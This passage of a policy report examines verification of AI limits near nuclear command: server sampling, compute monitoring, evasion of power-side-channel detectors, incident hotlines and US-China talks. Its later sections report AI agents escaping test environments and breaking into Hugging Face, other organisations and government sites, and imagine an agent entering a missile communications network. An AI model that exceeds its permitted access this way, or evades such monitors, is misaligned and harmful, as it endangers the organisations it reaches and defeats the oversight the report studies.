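The inspectors have about a 68 per cent chance of finding at least one server with the bad software. To reach 95 per cent, they would have to test 90 servers. Or they could return and test a new random sample of 40, which would raise the combined chance to about 90 per cent if the owner had left the bad software in place.

These figures assume that a test never misses unapproved software. If it catches only 80 per cent of cases, the chance of detection from a single visit falls to about 58 per cent. The inspectors must also choose the sample themselves and give the owner no time to remove unapproved software. Replacing a program takes minutes, so inspectors would have to give much less notice than they do for missiles, and the host might need to freeze all software changes once they had announced the sample.

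Under New START a few hidden warheads hardly mattered, but one server may be enough to break a rule about launch orders. If only one of 200 units is bad, inspectors who test 40 have a 20 per cent chance of finding it, and they would have to test 190 for a 95 per cent chance. Sampling suits rules that a state would gain little by breaking on a small scale. For launch-order equipment, which is much less numerous, inspectors would do better to examine every unit.

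The calculation covers only the servers on the list. If the owner keeps the five in an undeclared room, inspectors could test all 200 and find nothing.

### Would a nuclear power let anyone in?

An obvious objection is that no nuclear power would admit foreign inspectors to its command system. Even people who want tighter controls on AI tend to agree. *Beyond the Rome Declaration* advises the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, where Russia and the NATO countries discuss military transparency, not to seek disclosure of sensitive nuclear systems. In Townhall's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology* (2026), a former American nuclear war planner dismisses "a fantasy inspection regime for every line of code". He wants treaties to cover things outsiders can observe, such as military deployment, computing power and prohibited missions.

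Governments could instead inspect their own systems. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) calls on every nuclear-armed state to carry out a new kind of fail-safe review, an internal examination of safeguards that takes AI into account. The European Leadership Network (2024) had drafted questions for such reviews, including how thoroughly they test warning and command systems for vulnerability to cyberattacks on new technology. A national review can examine software, codes and war plans that a state would not show to foreigners, so it may well prevent more accidents than an inspection treaty would. But a rival would have little reason to trust the results, because the state is reviewing itself.

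The objection to inspecting the core of the system is strong, but outsiders already look at some of its outer parts, such as delivery vehicles, or could do so with fewer drawbacks. American and Russian inspectors counted warheads on missiles for years, and Lamberth and Scharre suggest regulating features of AI-enabled weapons that are visible from outside, such as size and payload. A ban on uncrewed aircraft that carry nuclear weapons would fit that approach, since inspectors can see whether a bomber has a cockpit. However, they could not be sure that the bomber needs a crew to fly, and the ban would not affect the advice that reaches a president.

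Inspectors could also check the screens through which AI advises people. *Beyond the Rome Declaration* says that decision-makers must at least know when AI has generated an assessment, and be able to challenge its assumptions and stated confidence. At a site far from any command post, a host could show inspectors a copy of a warning display loaded with an invented attack. They could see whether it labels the AI's conclusions and shows them separately from the radar and satellite data. To confirm that the copy matches the display in use, a jointly built device could compare the hashes of the two programs. The host would have to allow that device into the command post, but not the inspectors.

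Exercises might reveal more about actual habits. Foreign observers could see whether two people act and time the interval between the briefing and the order. A host can stage an exercise that differs from its real procedure, but its crews then have to learn both, and anyone who learns the secret one might talk. That risk may be enough to discourage cheating. According to an article in War on the Rocks, verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists". A government determined to automate its launch orders would decline to host the observers.

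## Monitoring the computing power used to build and run models

A state that refuses to let observers near a command post might still accept checks at the data centres where developers train large models. Researchers who study these checks usually start with computing power, or compute, because it is AI's closest equivalent to fissile material. Nobody can build a nuclear weapon without enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either takes large plants that are hard to hide. The IAEA therefore tracks the material rather than the knowledge of how to use it. Training a large model likewise takes thousands of specialised chips, a lot of electricity and buildings with heavy cooling equipment.

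Very few companies can make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. An inspectorate could count the chips as they left a handful of factories. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) explain in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that other ingredients of AI are harder to track, because electricity has too many other uses and algorithms and data take up too little space.

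Compute is only partly comparable to fissile material. It has far more civilian uses, as Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) note in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. Plutonium also stays in the weapon, while chips that have finished training one model can start on another, and someone can carry the trained model out of the building on a portable drive. Physics sets how much plutonium a bomb needs, but the compute needed for a given AI capability falls as programmers find better methods. Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that any compute limit could hold indefinitely. They see monitoring as a way to understand the newest capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

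### How big a training run is

Suppose a training run needs 10^26 operations and lasts 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. Assume that each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, after allowing for the time it spends waiting for data. The run then needs

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 7,776,000) ≈ 32,000 chips

If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, the site needs about 45 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten use roughly 1 kilowatt per chip, which gives 32 megawatts. Both figures are well above 10 megawatts, the level at which Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably identify a data centre, mainly by its cooling equipment.

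The same assumptions give very different results for other sizes of run:

| Operations in the run | Chips needed for 90 days | Power | Above 10 megawatts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 320 | 0.45 megawatts | No |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts | No |
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 45 megawatts | Yes |
| 10^27 | 320,000 | 450 megawatts | Yes |

Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above a set number of operations. The limit is 10^24 in one proposal, 10^25 in another and 10^27 in the other two. Satellites could help enforce the highest limit but not the lowest, because a hundred chips could complete 10^24 operations in about 290 days and would fit in a 12-metre shipping container with no distinctive cooling outside.

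A violator could also spread a larger training run over a longer period. Over two years, 10^26 operations would take about 4,000 chips and 5.5 megawatts, though other developers might have built better models by then. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis of satellite images and assumes that nobody has tried to disguise the building.

### Inside the chip and on the cable

Baker and colleagues wrote the most detailed account of how states could monitor compute, a working paper for the American research organisation RAND that had not gone through peer review. They drew on published research and 18 expert interviews, and they considered only activities that use thousands of chips for months. Inspectors would have to establish that:

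- each declared run happened as its owner described it;
- the resulting model meets the agreed rule;
- the known data centres did nothing else on a large scale;
- no large data centres are hidden.

A violator would look for the weakest of these checks, so Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Each is meant to cover all four points, so that if one fails, the others can compensate.

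In the first layer, AI chips log which model, code and data they have used and sign the log, which is a form of attestation. This requires cooperation from the chips' owner, designers and manufacturers. Several companies already sell or plan chips with some of the necessary features. The UK AI Security Institute has used such features to run safety tests confidentially in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic.

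A government would be a much stronger attacker than chip companies usually plan for. Intel reported that people had found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's products of this kind in 2024. Engineers usually can't repair a flaw in finished hardware, so states might have to replace the chips. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips would cost $120 billion.

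The second layer is a network tap, a device that copies a random sample of the data that chips exchange. Inspectors check whether the sample fits the declared work. Both sides have to vet the device, because it could also be used for spying. Engineers could add taps to existing data centres, but they would have to redesign some of the hardware around individual chips to capture everything that passes between them.

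Cankaya and colleagues have designed a simpler tap for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. It hashes all the traffic and sends only the hashes to the inspectors, while the owner keeps the data. Inspectors can later choose some of the hashes, and the owner has to submit the matching data to a secure facility for checking. If the owner had misreported one record in 1,000, a random sample of 3,200 records would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one false record, however much data had passed through. Optical splitters let each side watch what the other's equipment sends, so neither has to trust the other's processors.

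Nobody has built this device yet. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. They estimate that information hidden in small variations in a model's answers could still leak out, in the worst case at 40 million bits a second from a data centre with 200,000 chips. That is fast enough to smuggle out a 70-gigabyte model in about four hours. At the same rate per chip, smuggling it out of a military site with 1,000 chips would take about a month.

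### Reading the power supply

The third layer uses sensors to measure power, heat or electromagnetic emissions. Inspectors would use the readings to estimate the total work the chips did. They would re-run random parts of the declared work on computers that both sides trust to check it, then subtract the declared work from the total. The chips' owner has to allow the sensors, but the chip manufacturers don't have to take part. The most precise version needs a sensor for every chip, which could mean making and installing millions of them.

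Such accounting always leaves a gap. Suppose 10,000 chips run for 90 days, which makes 21.6 million chip-hours, and inspectors can account for 20 million. At the speed assumed earlier, the remaining 1.6 million would be enough for about 2.3 × 10^24 operations. That is only about 2 per cent of a 10^26 run, so inspectors could still enforce a limit of 10^26, but not one of 10^24, which the missing chip-hours would be enough to exceed.

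Three studies from autumn 2026 tested whether power readings can distinguish training from inference, which means running a finished model. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their software told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were new to it. Training stands out mainly because the chip periodically updates the model's parameters, which it doesn't do during inference.

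Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways. For three of the disguises, their improved detector caught at least 99 per cent of cases, even though it had been given no examples of the disguise being tested. For the fourth, it caught only 48 to 88 per cent, but adding a rule to detect the updates raised this to at least 98 per cent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

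Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, trained a monitor only on the supply current recorded during permitted work and had it flag anything else. Using one H200 GPU and a very small model, he hid 188 episodes of training among inference. The monitor caught all of them, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate, but at that rate a site with 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. The method also depends on recordings that contain only permitted work. If the owner secretly runs training while inspectors make those recordings, the monitor can miss later training without any sign that something is wrong.

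A meter on the building's main power supply would be much less intrusive. In a large training run, the chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the whole site's power use rises and falls regularly. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that a meter taking two readings a second could detect at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs. Only one of the eight disguises tested worked well, hiding training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the meter still caught at least 87 per cent of runs disguised this way. In small-scale tests, training with this disguise also took roughly two to four times as much compute to get the same result.

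These results are promising for a limit on training, because a disguise that doubles the resources a run needs also makes the site larger and easier to find. But the figures for the building's meter come from simulated data centres, and the other two studies each used a single chip. The meter also responds to the rhythm rather than to training itself, so other machinery with a similar cycle could set it off.

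### The people who would know

The other three layers rely on people. The fourth layer, whistleblower programmes, draws on what employees know about what their data centre actually did. The state has to let employees see some of their employer's declarations and meet inspectors regularly in person, which makes it harder to silence them. In the fifth layer, inspectors interview staff on agreed subjects and look for inconsistencies. The sixth layer, national intelligence, uses informants, intercepted messages and hacking, and needs no cooperation from the state being watched.

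States could use all three at short notice, since none requires new technology. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work. However, other countries may find it hard to judge evidence from a secret source, and states with weak intelligence services would have to rely on stronger ones.

Large projects are harder to keep secret. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. But Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective these layers are, because a violator could use a small, carefully vetted group, and AI may reduce the number of people a project needs. A nuclear command already works with small, vetted groups and can treat disclosure as a serious crime, so whistleblowing and interviews would probably work better at a commercial AI company than in a nuclear command.

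### Tracking chips instead of buildings

Baker and colleagues would verify where chips go after they leave the factory, and search for hidden buildings only as a supplement. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) also prefer tracking chips, for the further reason that developers are getting better at spreading one training run across several sites. A violator might combine several data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each, so inspectors may have to monitor quite small sites.

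Scher and Thiergart also rely more on physical access to make up for technology that isn't ready. Inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras immediately, if governments let them in. Most of the other methods need years of research. A possible exception is a type of secure processor that engineers could attach to existing chips. Scher and Thiergart think this processor could be designed and tested in less than two years.

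Chips could also report their own location. A chip would answer signals from servers around the world, and the delay would show roughly how far away it was. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond and nothing travels faster, so a reply that arrives within two milliseconds of the signal being sent must come from a chip less than 300 kilometres away. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret signing key could send the reply from somewhere else.

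Another of their proposals would make large training runs impractical without anyone examining the software. Engineers would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections could easily carry a chatbot's answer, which is a few kilobytes. In training, the groups would have to repeatedly exchange corrections to the whole model. For a model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, each exchange would be 140 gigabytes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, includes limits of this kind and also provides for monitoring the power, heat and network traffic of data centres from outside.

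Existing chips are harder to deal with. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Much of the rest could probably be traced, but they estimate that around a million would remain unaccounted for. At the speed assumed earlier, a million chips could carry out about 30 training runs of 10^26 operations at once. These chips probably belong to many different owners, but Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out deliberately hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips. If every new chip went to a monitored site, the hidden stock would stop growing and gradually fall behind newer hardware.

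### A model that fits on one chip

All these methods are much less useful after a model has been trained. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 70 gigabytes and can run on one or a few high-end chips, depending on their memory. One chip at 1.4 kilowatts uses less power than many electric kettles, while the training run in the earlier example needed 45 megawatts. A military site could run such a model without any visible change to its power use or cooling.

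Adapting an existing model to military work does not need much compute either. A common rule of thumb for training is six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of text. To train all 70 billion parameters on another billion tokens, such as a large collection of intelligence reports, would take

6 × 70 billion × 1 billion = 4.2 × 10^20 operations

Sixteen chips could do this in about 18 hours. Even the draft treaty, which has the strictest limits of the eight proposals, would only ban modifications to finished models that use more than 10^23 operations, over 200 times as many as this would take. Its monitoring would begin at clusters equivalent to 16 H100 chips, so it would not cover a single chip running the adapted model in a warning centre.

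If the threshold were lowered to one chip, inspectors would have to search every military building, and finding a chip would reveal little about its use. Inspectors could use the power probes to distinguish training from inference, but not to determine whether a model is summarising weather reports or assessing a missile attack. Someone would also have to attach the probes inside the site, and nuclear powers are least likely to grant that kind of access. Baker and colleagues say that monitoring might support rules limiting specialised military models, but add that small-scale AI may be enough for narrow military uses.

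### Which rules monitoring could support

Compute monitoring is best suited to rules about the largest models. States could agree to announce training runs above 10^26 operations, cap them, or require tests before developers release the resulting models. Baker and colleagues give the example of testing how much a new model would help people obtain weapons of mass destruction. Monitoring could help show that the developer had submitted the model it actually trained and was not training a more capable one elsewhere. A testing requirement would come too late for models already public, since nobody can recall all the copies.

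States could also declare their large military data centres, with the location, power supply and number of chips at each. Rivals could compare the declarations with satellite images, as they once did with missile bases, and count the chips if they were allowed inside. These checks would show how quickly a military was expanding its computing power and might reveal a large training programme, but would not show what the finished models were for. For sites well below 10 megawatts, other states would have to rely mainly on the declarations or on their intelligence services.

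Compute monitoring would do almost nothing to verify a promise to keep AI out of nuclear warning or to stop it from selecting nuclear targets. A government could declare every data centre, stay below every training limit and still install a downloaded model in its warning centre. Inspectors would need access to the warning centre to detect that.

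## Disclosure, notification and incident channels

A government that keeps inspectors out of its warning centre can still describe what it has installed there, announce exercises in advance and tell a rival when something has gone wrong. Diplomats call such steps confidence-building measures. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research organisation, distinguishes them from arms control, in which states agree not to develop, field or use certain weapons. Confidence-building measures mostly do not restrict weapons themselves and are meant to prevent a war that neither side wants. States share information, admit observers, set rules for forces that meet each other, or limit how ready their forces are to fight. A promise to keep AI out of launch-order equipment would be arms control, while notifying a rival of new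 software in a warning centre would be a confidence-building measure.

In *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, a study for the Institute for Security and Technology, Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023) count a state's promise to renounce AI in certain weapon systems as a confidence-building measure. Their other three groups of measures are common standards, training for officials and better crisis communications. They focused on confidence-building measures partly because they saw little prospect of full arms control for AI while governments remain unsure how it will help or harm them.

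Such measures can help even when they fail to keep the peace. The rules China and India had agreed on for their disputed border did not prevent the clashes of 2020. But both armies generally avoided using firearms, as the rules required, and CNAS thinks this probably reduced deaths.

### How the Cold War agreements worked

After the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline between their leaders in 1963. Washington used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculations, according to War on the Rocks. A 1971 agreement required each side to notify the other at once if its warning systems detected unidentified objects or if something seemed to be interfering with those systems or their communications, where either event could create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement would cover an AI agent that disrupted a warning network, but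 China is not a party to it.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with US and Soviet warships and aircraft that shadowed and harassed each other. It banned captains from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other navy's ships, and required them to signal their manoeuvres. Officers from both navies met every year to review incidents. Some captains were still ordered to break the rules, as when Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea in 1988. The agreement worked without inspectors because each captain could see what the other ship was doing.

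Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and Russia give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, including the planned date and the areas of launch and impact. The other side's satellites will detect the launch anyway. With the notice, the officers who read the satellite data know what to expect and can check whether the missile goes where the sender said it would. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it promised to keep sending these notices.

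The notices go through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the two governments agreed in 1987 to set up in the US State Department and the Soviet defence ministry. Staff work there around the clock and exchange written messages in fixed formats, so nobody has to compose or translate new text in a hurry. In 2013 the governments extended the centres' role to cyber incidents.

A notice also has to reach the people who monitor for attacks. In January 1995 scientists launched a rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had told Moscow in advance, but the message never reached the Russian radar crews, who thought the rocket might be a missile from an American submarine. Officers activated the briefcase that Boris Yeltsin would have used to order a nuclear strike, and stood down only when it became clear that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

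### What states could tell each other about AI

The least demanding proposal is for militaries to publish their doctrine. The Pentagon did so in 2020, when it adopted principles requiring its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. CNAS sees some value in publishing doctrine even if rivals are sceptical, because officials who want more caution can cite the document when arguing with their own colleagues. But a doctrine could reassure readers too much if it has the same gap as the 2024 Biden-Xi statement, which covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the software that writes the attack assessment.

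Militaries could also describe how they test AI systems. CNAS worries about a race to the bottom, in which each military rushes its systems into service because it believes the others are doing so. Evidence that a rival tests carefully would remove some of the reason to rush. But the pressure to skip tests is greatest just before and during a war, so a description written in peacetime may be out of date when it matters most. A military can also follow its published procedure exactly and still test the wrong situations, as with the warning system that passes 3,000 ordinary trials and fails in a crisis.

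Advance notice of exercises would help a rival recognise a burst of activity in a command network as practice. CNAS similarly suggests a direct military channel for autonomous vehicles, through which one side could explain how its machines will behave in a contested area and the other could ask questions. States can exploit the thresholds in such arrangements. Under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency, states must invite observers once an exercise involves 13,000 troops. Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 for their Zapad exercise in 2017, and several Western governments believed the true number was far higher. Those governments could estimate troop numbers from satellite pictures, but outsiders cannot count the AI models taking part in a command exercise. A state could also use an announced exercise to hide real preparations.

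A staged exercise could also mislead observers the host invites. They might watch a crew argue over radar data for ten minutes and leave reassured, not knowing that the host had switched off the program that normally interprets the data for the crew.

CNAS also lists marking, which would show how autonomous a drone or uncrewed ship is. An approaching captain could learn from a light or radio signal that nobody is steering and that a radio warning may get no reply. But an operator can quickly switch the vessel from remote control to autonomous operation, and may forget to change the signal or leave it wrong on purpose. An owner could also use the mark to blame the machine for a shot that a commander had ordered. Marking would do little inside a command post, where no outsider would see it. Developers could give AI agents an identifying tag on computer networks, but an agent that has escaped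 its owner's control might not carry it. Defenders who relied on tags could then mistake the agent for a human intruder.

The most ambitious of these measures would be an agreement on AI incidents, modelled on the 1972 agreement on naval incidents. It could combine rules of the road for autonomous systems and areas they must not enter, both of which CNAS proposes, with a duty to notify and an annual meeting of specialists. The meeting may be the most valuable part, because engineers and officers could examine a case after the tension had passed. The main weakness is that rivals would have to trust a government's control over its autonomous systems as well as its intentions. A captain can understand an instruction such as "defend our claims, but don't start a war", while an autonomous system follows its programming even where the result is not what its commander wanted. A government could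 therefore sign in good faith and still break the rules, and it might be unable to recall the system if the radio link failed.

### The agreement of September 2026

China and the United States agreed on an incident channel for AI in trade talks in September 2026. According to War on the Rocks, American officials proposed it to the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, when he met Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, in New York. In Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, China's commerce ministry dates the talks to 20–23 September. He Lifeng and Bessent were to establish an AI dialogue under the existing arrangements for economic consultations, and they had already held its first session.

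Donald Trump and Xi Jinping endorsed the plan at their summit in Washington that week, and each government then published its own account. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", to meet by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The White House also claimed that both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) calls these the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with its next exchange in November, and a channel for "AI incidents". China's foreign ministry did not confirm that Xi had adopted Trump's term, saying only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

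The difference in names could matter when someone has to decide whether to send an alert. Taken literally, "super intelligence" would cover only systems that surpass people, so it would exclude a simple tracking program that reports missiles that aren't there. The Trump administration uses the term for AI in general, so the two governments probably mean the same thing, but they have published no definition.

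The White House called the November meeting the "next exchange", which fits the Chinese account of a first session in September. Some reports treat the November meeting as the first, and one of them, Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, attributes that claim to the American side.

Neither government has explained which incidents call for an alert. In September, Berkowitz found this unclear, along with what a notification would contain. On 10 November, Bessent described the channel as a direct way for the two governments to alert each other to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also expected the dialogue to cover methods of testing models. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported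 that public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. It is also unclear whether the channel is operating.

The two sides had set the next session of the dialogue for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the preparations. It is not publicly known whether the session took place. Bessent described an understanding on human involvement in military decisions after a separate meeting, the Shenzhen summit of 19 November.

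### The military talks

Separately, the American and Chinese militaries' Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, led by Cynthia Carras of the Pentagon and Senior Colonel Wang Wei of the People's Liberation Army. The two sides discussed additional channels and ways to communicate quickly, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). In Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026), a Chinese defence ministry spokesperson said that this was the group's fourth meeting and that it had dealt with avoiding misunderstanding and miscalculation. Neither account mentions AI. The two militaries had agreed at the September summit to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, but the Pentagon gave no details of any specific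 agreement after the November talks.

Economic officials are therefore responsible for the AI channel, while the officers who would handle a military crisis have a separate forum that has not publicly taken up AI. An alert about nuclear command would have to pass from the treasury or the vice premier's office to the officers on duty. The Norwegian rocket notice of 1995 failed at a similar step, when it did not get from the people who received it to the people who needed it.

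The existing military hotline between the US and China has a poor record as well. Beijing suspended it in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed in November 2023 to restore it but have used it little since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which cites the South China Morning Post.

### Red lines and a dedicated hotline

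Shortly before the September summit, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai published proposals that cover both AI incidents and nuclear command. Both scholars belong to an unofficial dialogue on AI and security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, summarises their ideas.

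Sisson wants only humans to be authorised to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command or its strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would prohibit AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems, and would also protect energy, finance and healthcare. He asks for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments cannot use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy. He also proposes a military hotline just for AI incidents, which one government could use to tell the other that an unusual operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Neither government has publicly endorsed these proposals.

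The red lines would be hard to check, because the victim of a cyberattack can't see whether a person or a program started it. They could still be useful after an incident. Under Sisson's rule, a government whose AI attacked a nuclear network could not excuse itself by blaming the software, since it had promised never to give software the authority to start such an attack. But a government that admitted to such an accident would also be admitting that it had broken its promise, so it might prefer to say nothing.

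Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that Beijing would answer a hotline in time. Chinese officials refused American calls in February 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. Freeman says junior officers cannot act on their own and wait for the leadership to settle on a response, "which may take days if not longer". The experts in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue think an AI system interfering with nuclear command could leave a government only minutes to judge whether it was under attack. A new hotline would not bring a reply that quickly unless Beijing allowed someone of lower rank to pick up and respond.

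### An intruder in a nuclear network

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on computers by itself. The agent escapes its test environment and enters a Chinese military contractor's network, which is connected to a communications centre for China's missile forces. Chinese technicians notice the intrusion but can't tell its purpose, and an enemy planning a first strike might begin by cutting those communications. They could disconnect the centre, which would make some missile units harder to reach, or recommend sending mobile launchers out of their bases. American satellites might detect the launchers moving, and American officers would not know why.

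In 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concerns an attack by a large group of its agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI agents had also probed US government sites. Nuclear command networks should be much better protected than these targets, but their owners also have contractors with ordinary computers.

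For an incident channel, the most relevant part of the Hugging Face attack is how long it took to identify the probable source. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out. In the imagined case, the US government might have no idea at two in the morning that an American agent was involved. Beijing would then have to send the first useful message, a question such as whether the Americans recognised the activity. The 1971 agreement between Washington and Moscow likewise required the side that noticed interference with its warning systems to report it.

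If the Americans do know, they could send something like this:

| Part of the message | Why the receiver needs it | Why the sender may leave it out |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the agent, and whether anyone authorised the intrusion | To tell an accident from an attack | It admits fault and invites retaliation |
| When the intrusion began, and which accounts and addresses the agent used | To separate the agent's activity from that of other intruders | It may expose the sender's own surveillance |
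| Whether the agent is still running, and when the sender expects to stop it | To have a claim that technicians can check within minutes | The sender may turn out to be wrong |
| What the agent copied or changed | To know whether warning or launch equipment still works | It shows that the sender may now hold military secrets |
| What the sender does not yet know, and when the next message will come | To avoid mistaking a later correction for a lie | It makes the government look as if it has lost control |

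The message has to arrive before the Chinese side does something hard to reverse. Suppose the technicians must recommend within an hour whether to disconnect the centre. The American company takes 20 minutes to recognise its agent and ten to reach the right official. Other departments take 40 minutes to approve a text, and translating it and passing it to the technicians takes another 15. The message would arrive after 85 minutes, which is too late. If the two governments had agreed on a bilingual form that a duty officer could send without further approval, the last two steps might take 15 minutes instead of 55, and the message would arrive after 45. This saving depends on each government's own rules, including one that requires AI companies to report a runaway agent immediately.

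The Chinese side might not believe the message even then, because a government that had ordered the attack would have good reason to call it an accident. Suppose Chinese officials initially think an attack and an accident are equally likely. They expect the Americans to apologise after 90 per cent of accidents, but also after 60 per cent of deliberate attacks, as cover. An apology then lowers their estimate of the chance of a deliberate attack only from 50 to 40 per cent. A message that helps the technicians shut the agent out is better evidence, because an attacker would not want to help them. If attackers would send such a message only 10 per cent of the time, and honest senders still 90 per cent, the estimate falls from 50 to 10 per cent. The accounts, addresses and stopping time therefore matter more than any assurance about intentions.

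Even good evidence may not persuade officials who cannot judge it. Wehsener and colleagues found that policymakers lacked ways to evaluate AI-enabled systems because they were unfamiliar with AI. A general may not know whether an AI agent could have entered a missile network without being told to, and may find it easier to believe that someone ordered the intrusion. A state that had blamed its software for earlier intrusions would find it even harder to convince him otherwise.

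An unused channel can also make things worse. If Chinese officials expect the Americans to report any accident, they may treat silence as a sign of an attack, although the OpenAI case suggests that the owner may not yet know about it. The two governments could agree that either side may ask a question and that the other will at least confirm receipt within minutes. They could also practise with test messages and minor incidents. The American and Russian centres handled thousands of routine treaty notices, so their staff knew the format and the people at the other end before an emergency.

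## Sharing safety technology between rivals

Even governments that are preparing to fight each other can help each other prevent accidents, whereas an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong. Helping is in their own interest, because a false alarm in Beijing could lead China to launch missiles at American cities, however good the American systems were.

Suppose one state's command system has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of starting a nuclear war by mistake, and its rival's system has a one-in-1,000 chance. The total risk is about 0.11 per cent a year. If the first state made its system perfect, the total would fall by only 9 per cent. Halving the rival's risk would cut the total by 45 per cent, and might cost less if the rival had not yet made the easy improvements.

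### A lock that needs a code

The usual precedent is the permissive action link (PAL), a lock that stops anyone from using a nuclear weapon without a code. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered such locks for American weapons assigned to NATO forces in Europe, where only a few American guards kept some allied crews from using them. The first PALs were little more than combination locks. Later ones were switches inside the weapon that kept its arming circuit open until someone entered the right code.

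A thief who could try one code a minute would get through all 10,000 four-digit codes in about a week. Engineers therefore made the weapon disable itself after a set number of wrong attempts. If the limit were ten, the thief would have a 0.1 per cent chance of guessing a four-digit code and a 0.001 per cent chance of guessing a six-digit one.

Permissive action links (PALs) protect against theft and crews who act without orders. They can't stop a leader who has the codes from launching because he or she believes a false warning, which is the main danger with AI in decision support.

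The United States wanted the Soviet Union to have such locks too, and John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described them in a public speech in December 1962. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that Washington shared basic PAL designs with Moscow in the early 1960s. According to the paper, this was possible because both sides saw the benefit of preventing accidental escalation, and because early PALs were simple enough to explain without giving away weapon secrets. Soviet engineers already knew how to build locks and knew their own warheads, so the idea was most of what they needed. The Soviet Union later developed its own locks, though it is hard to tell how much they owed to the American example.

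### Why later transfers stalled

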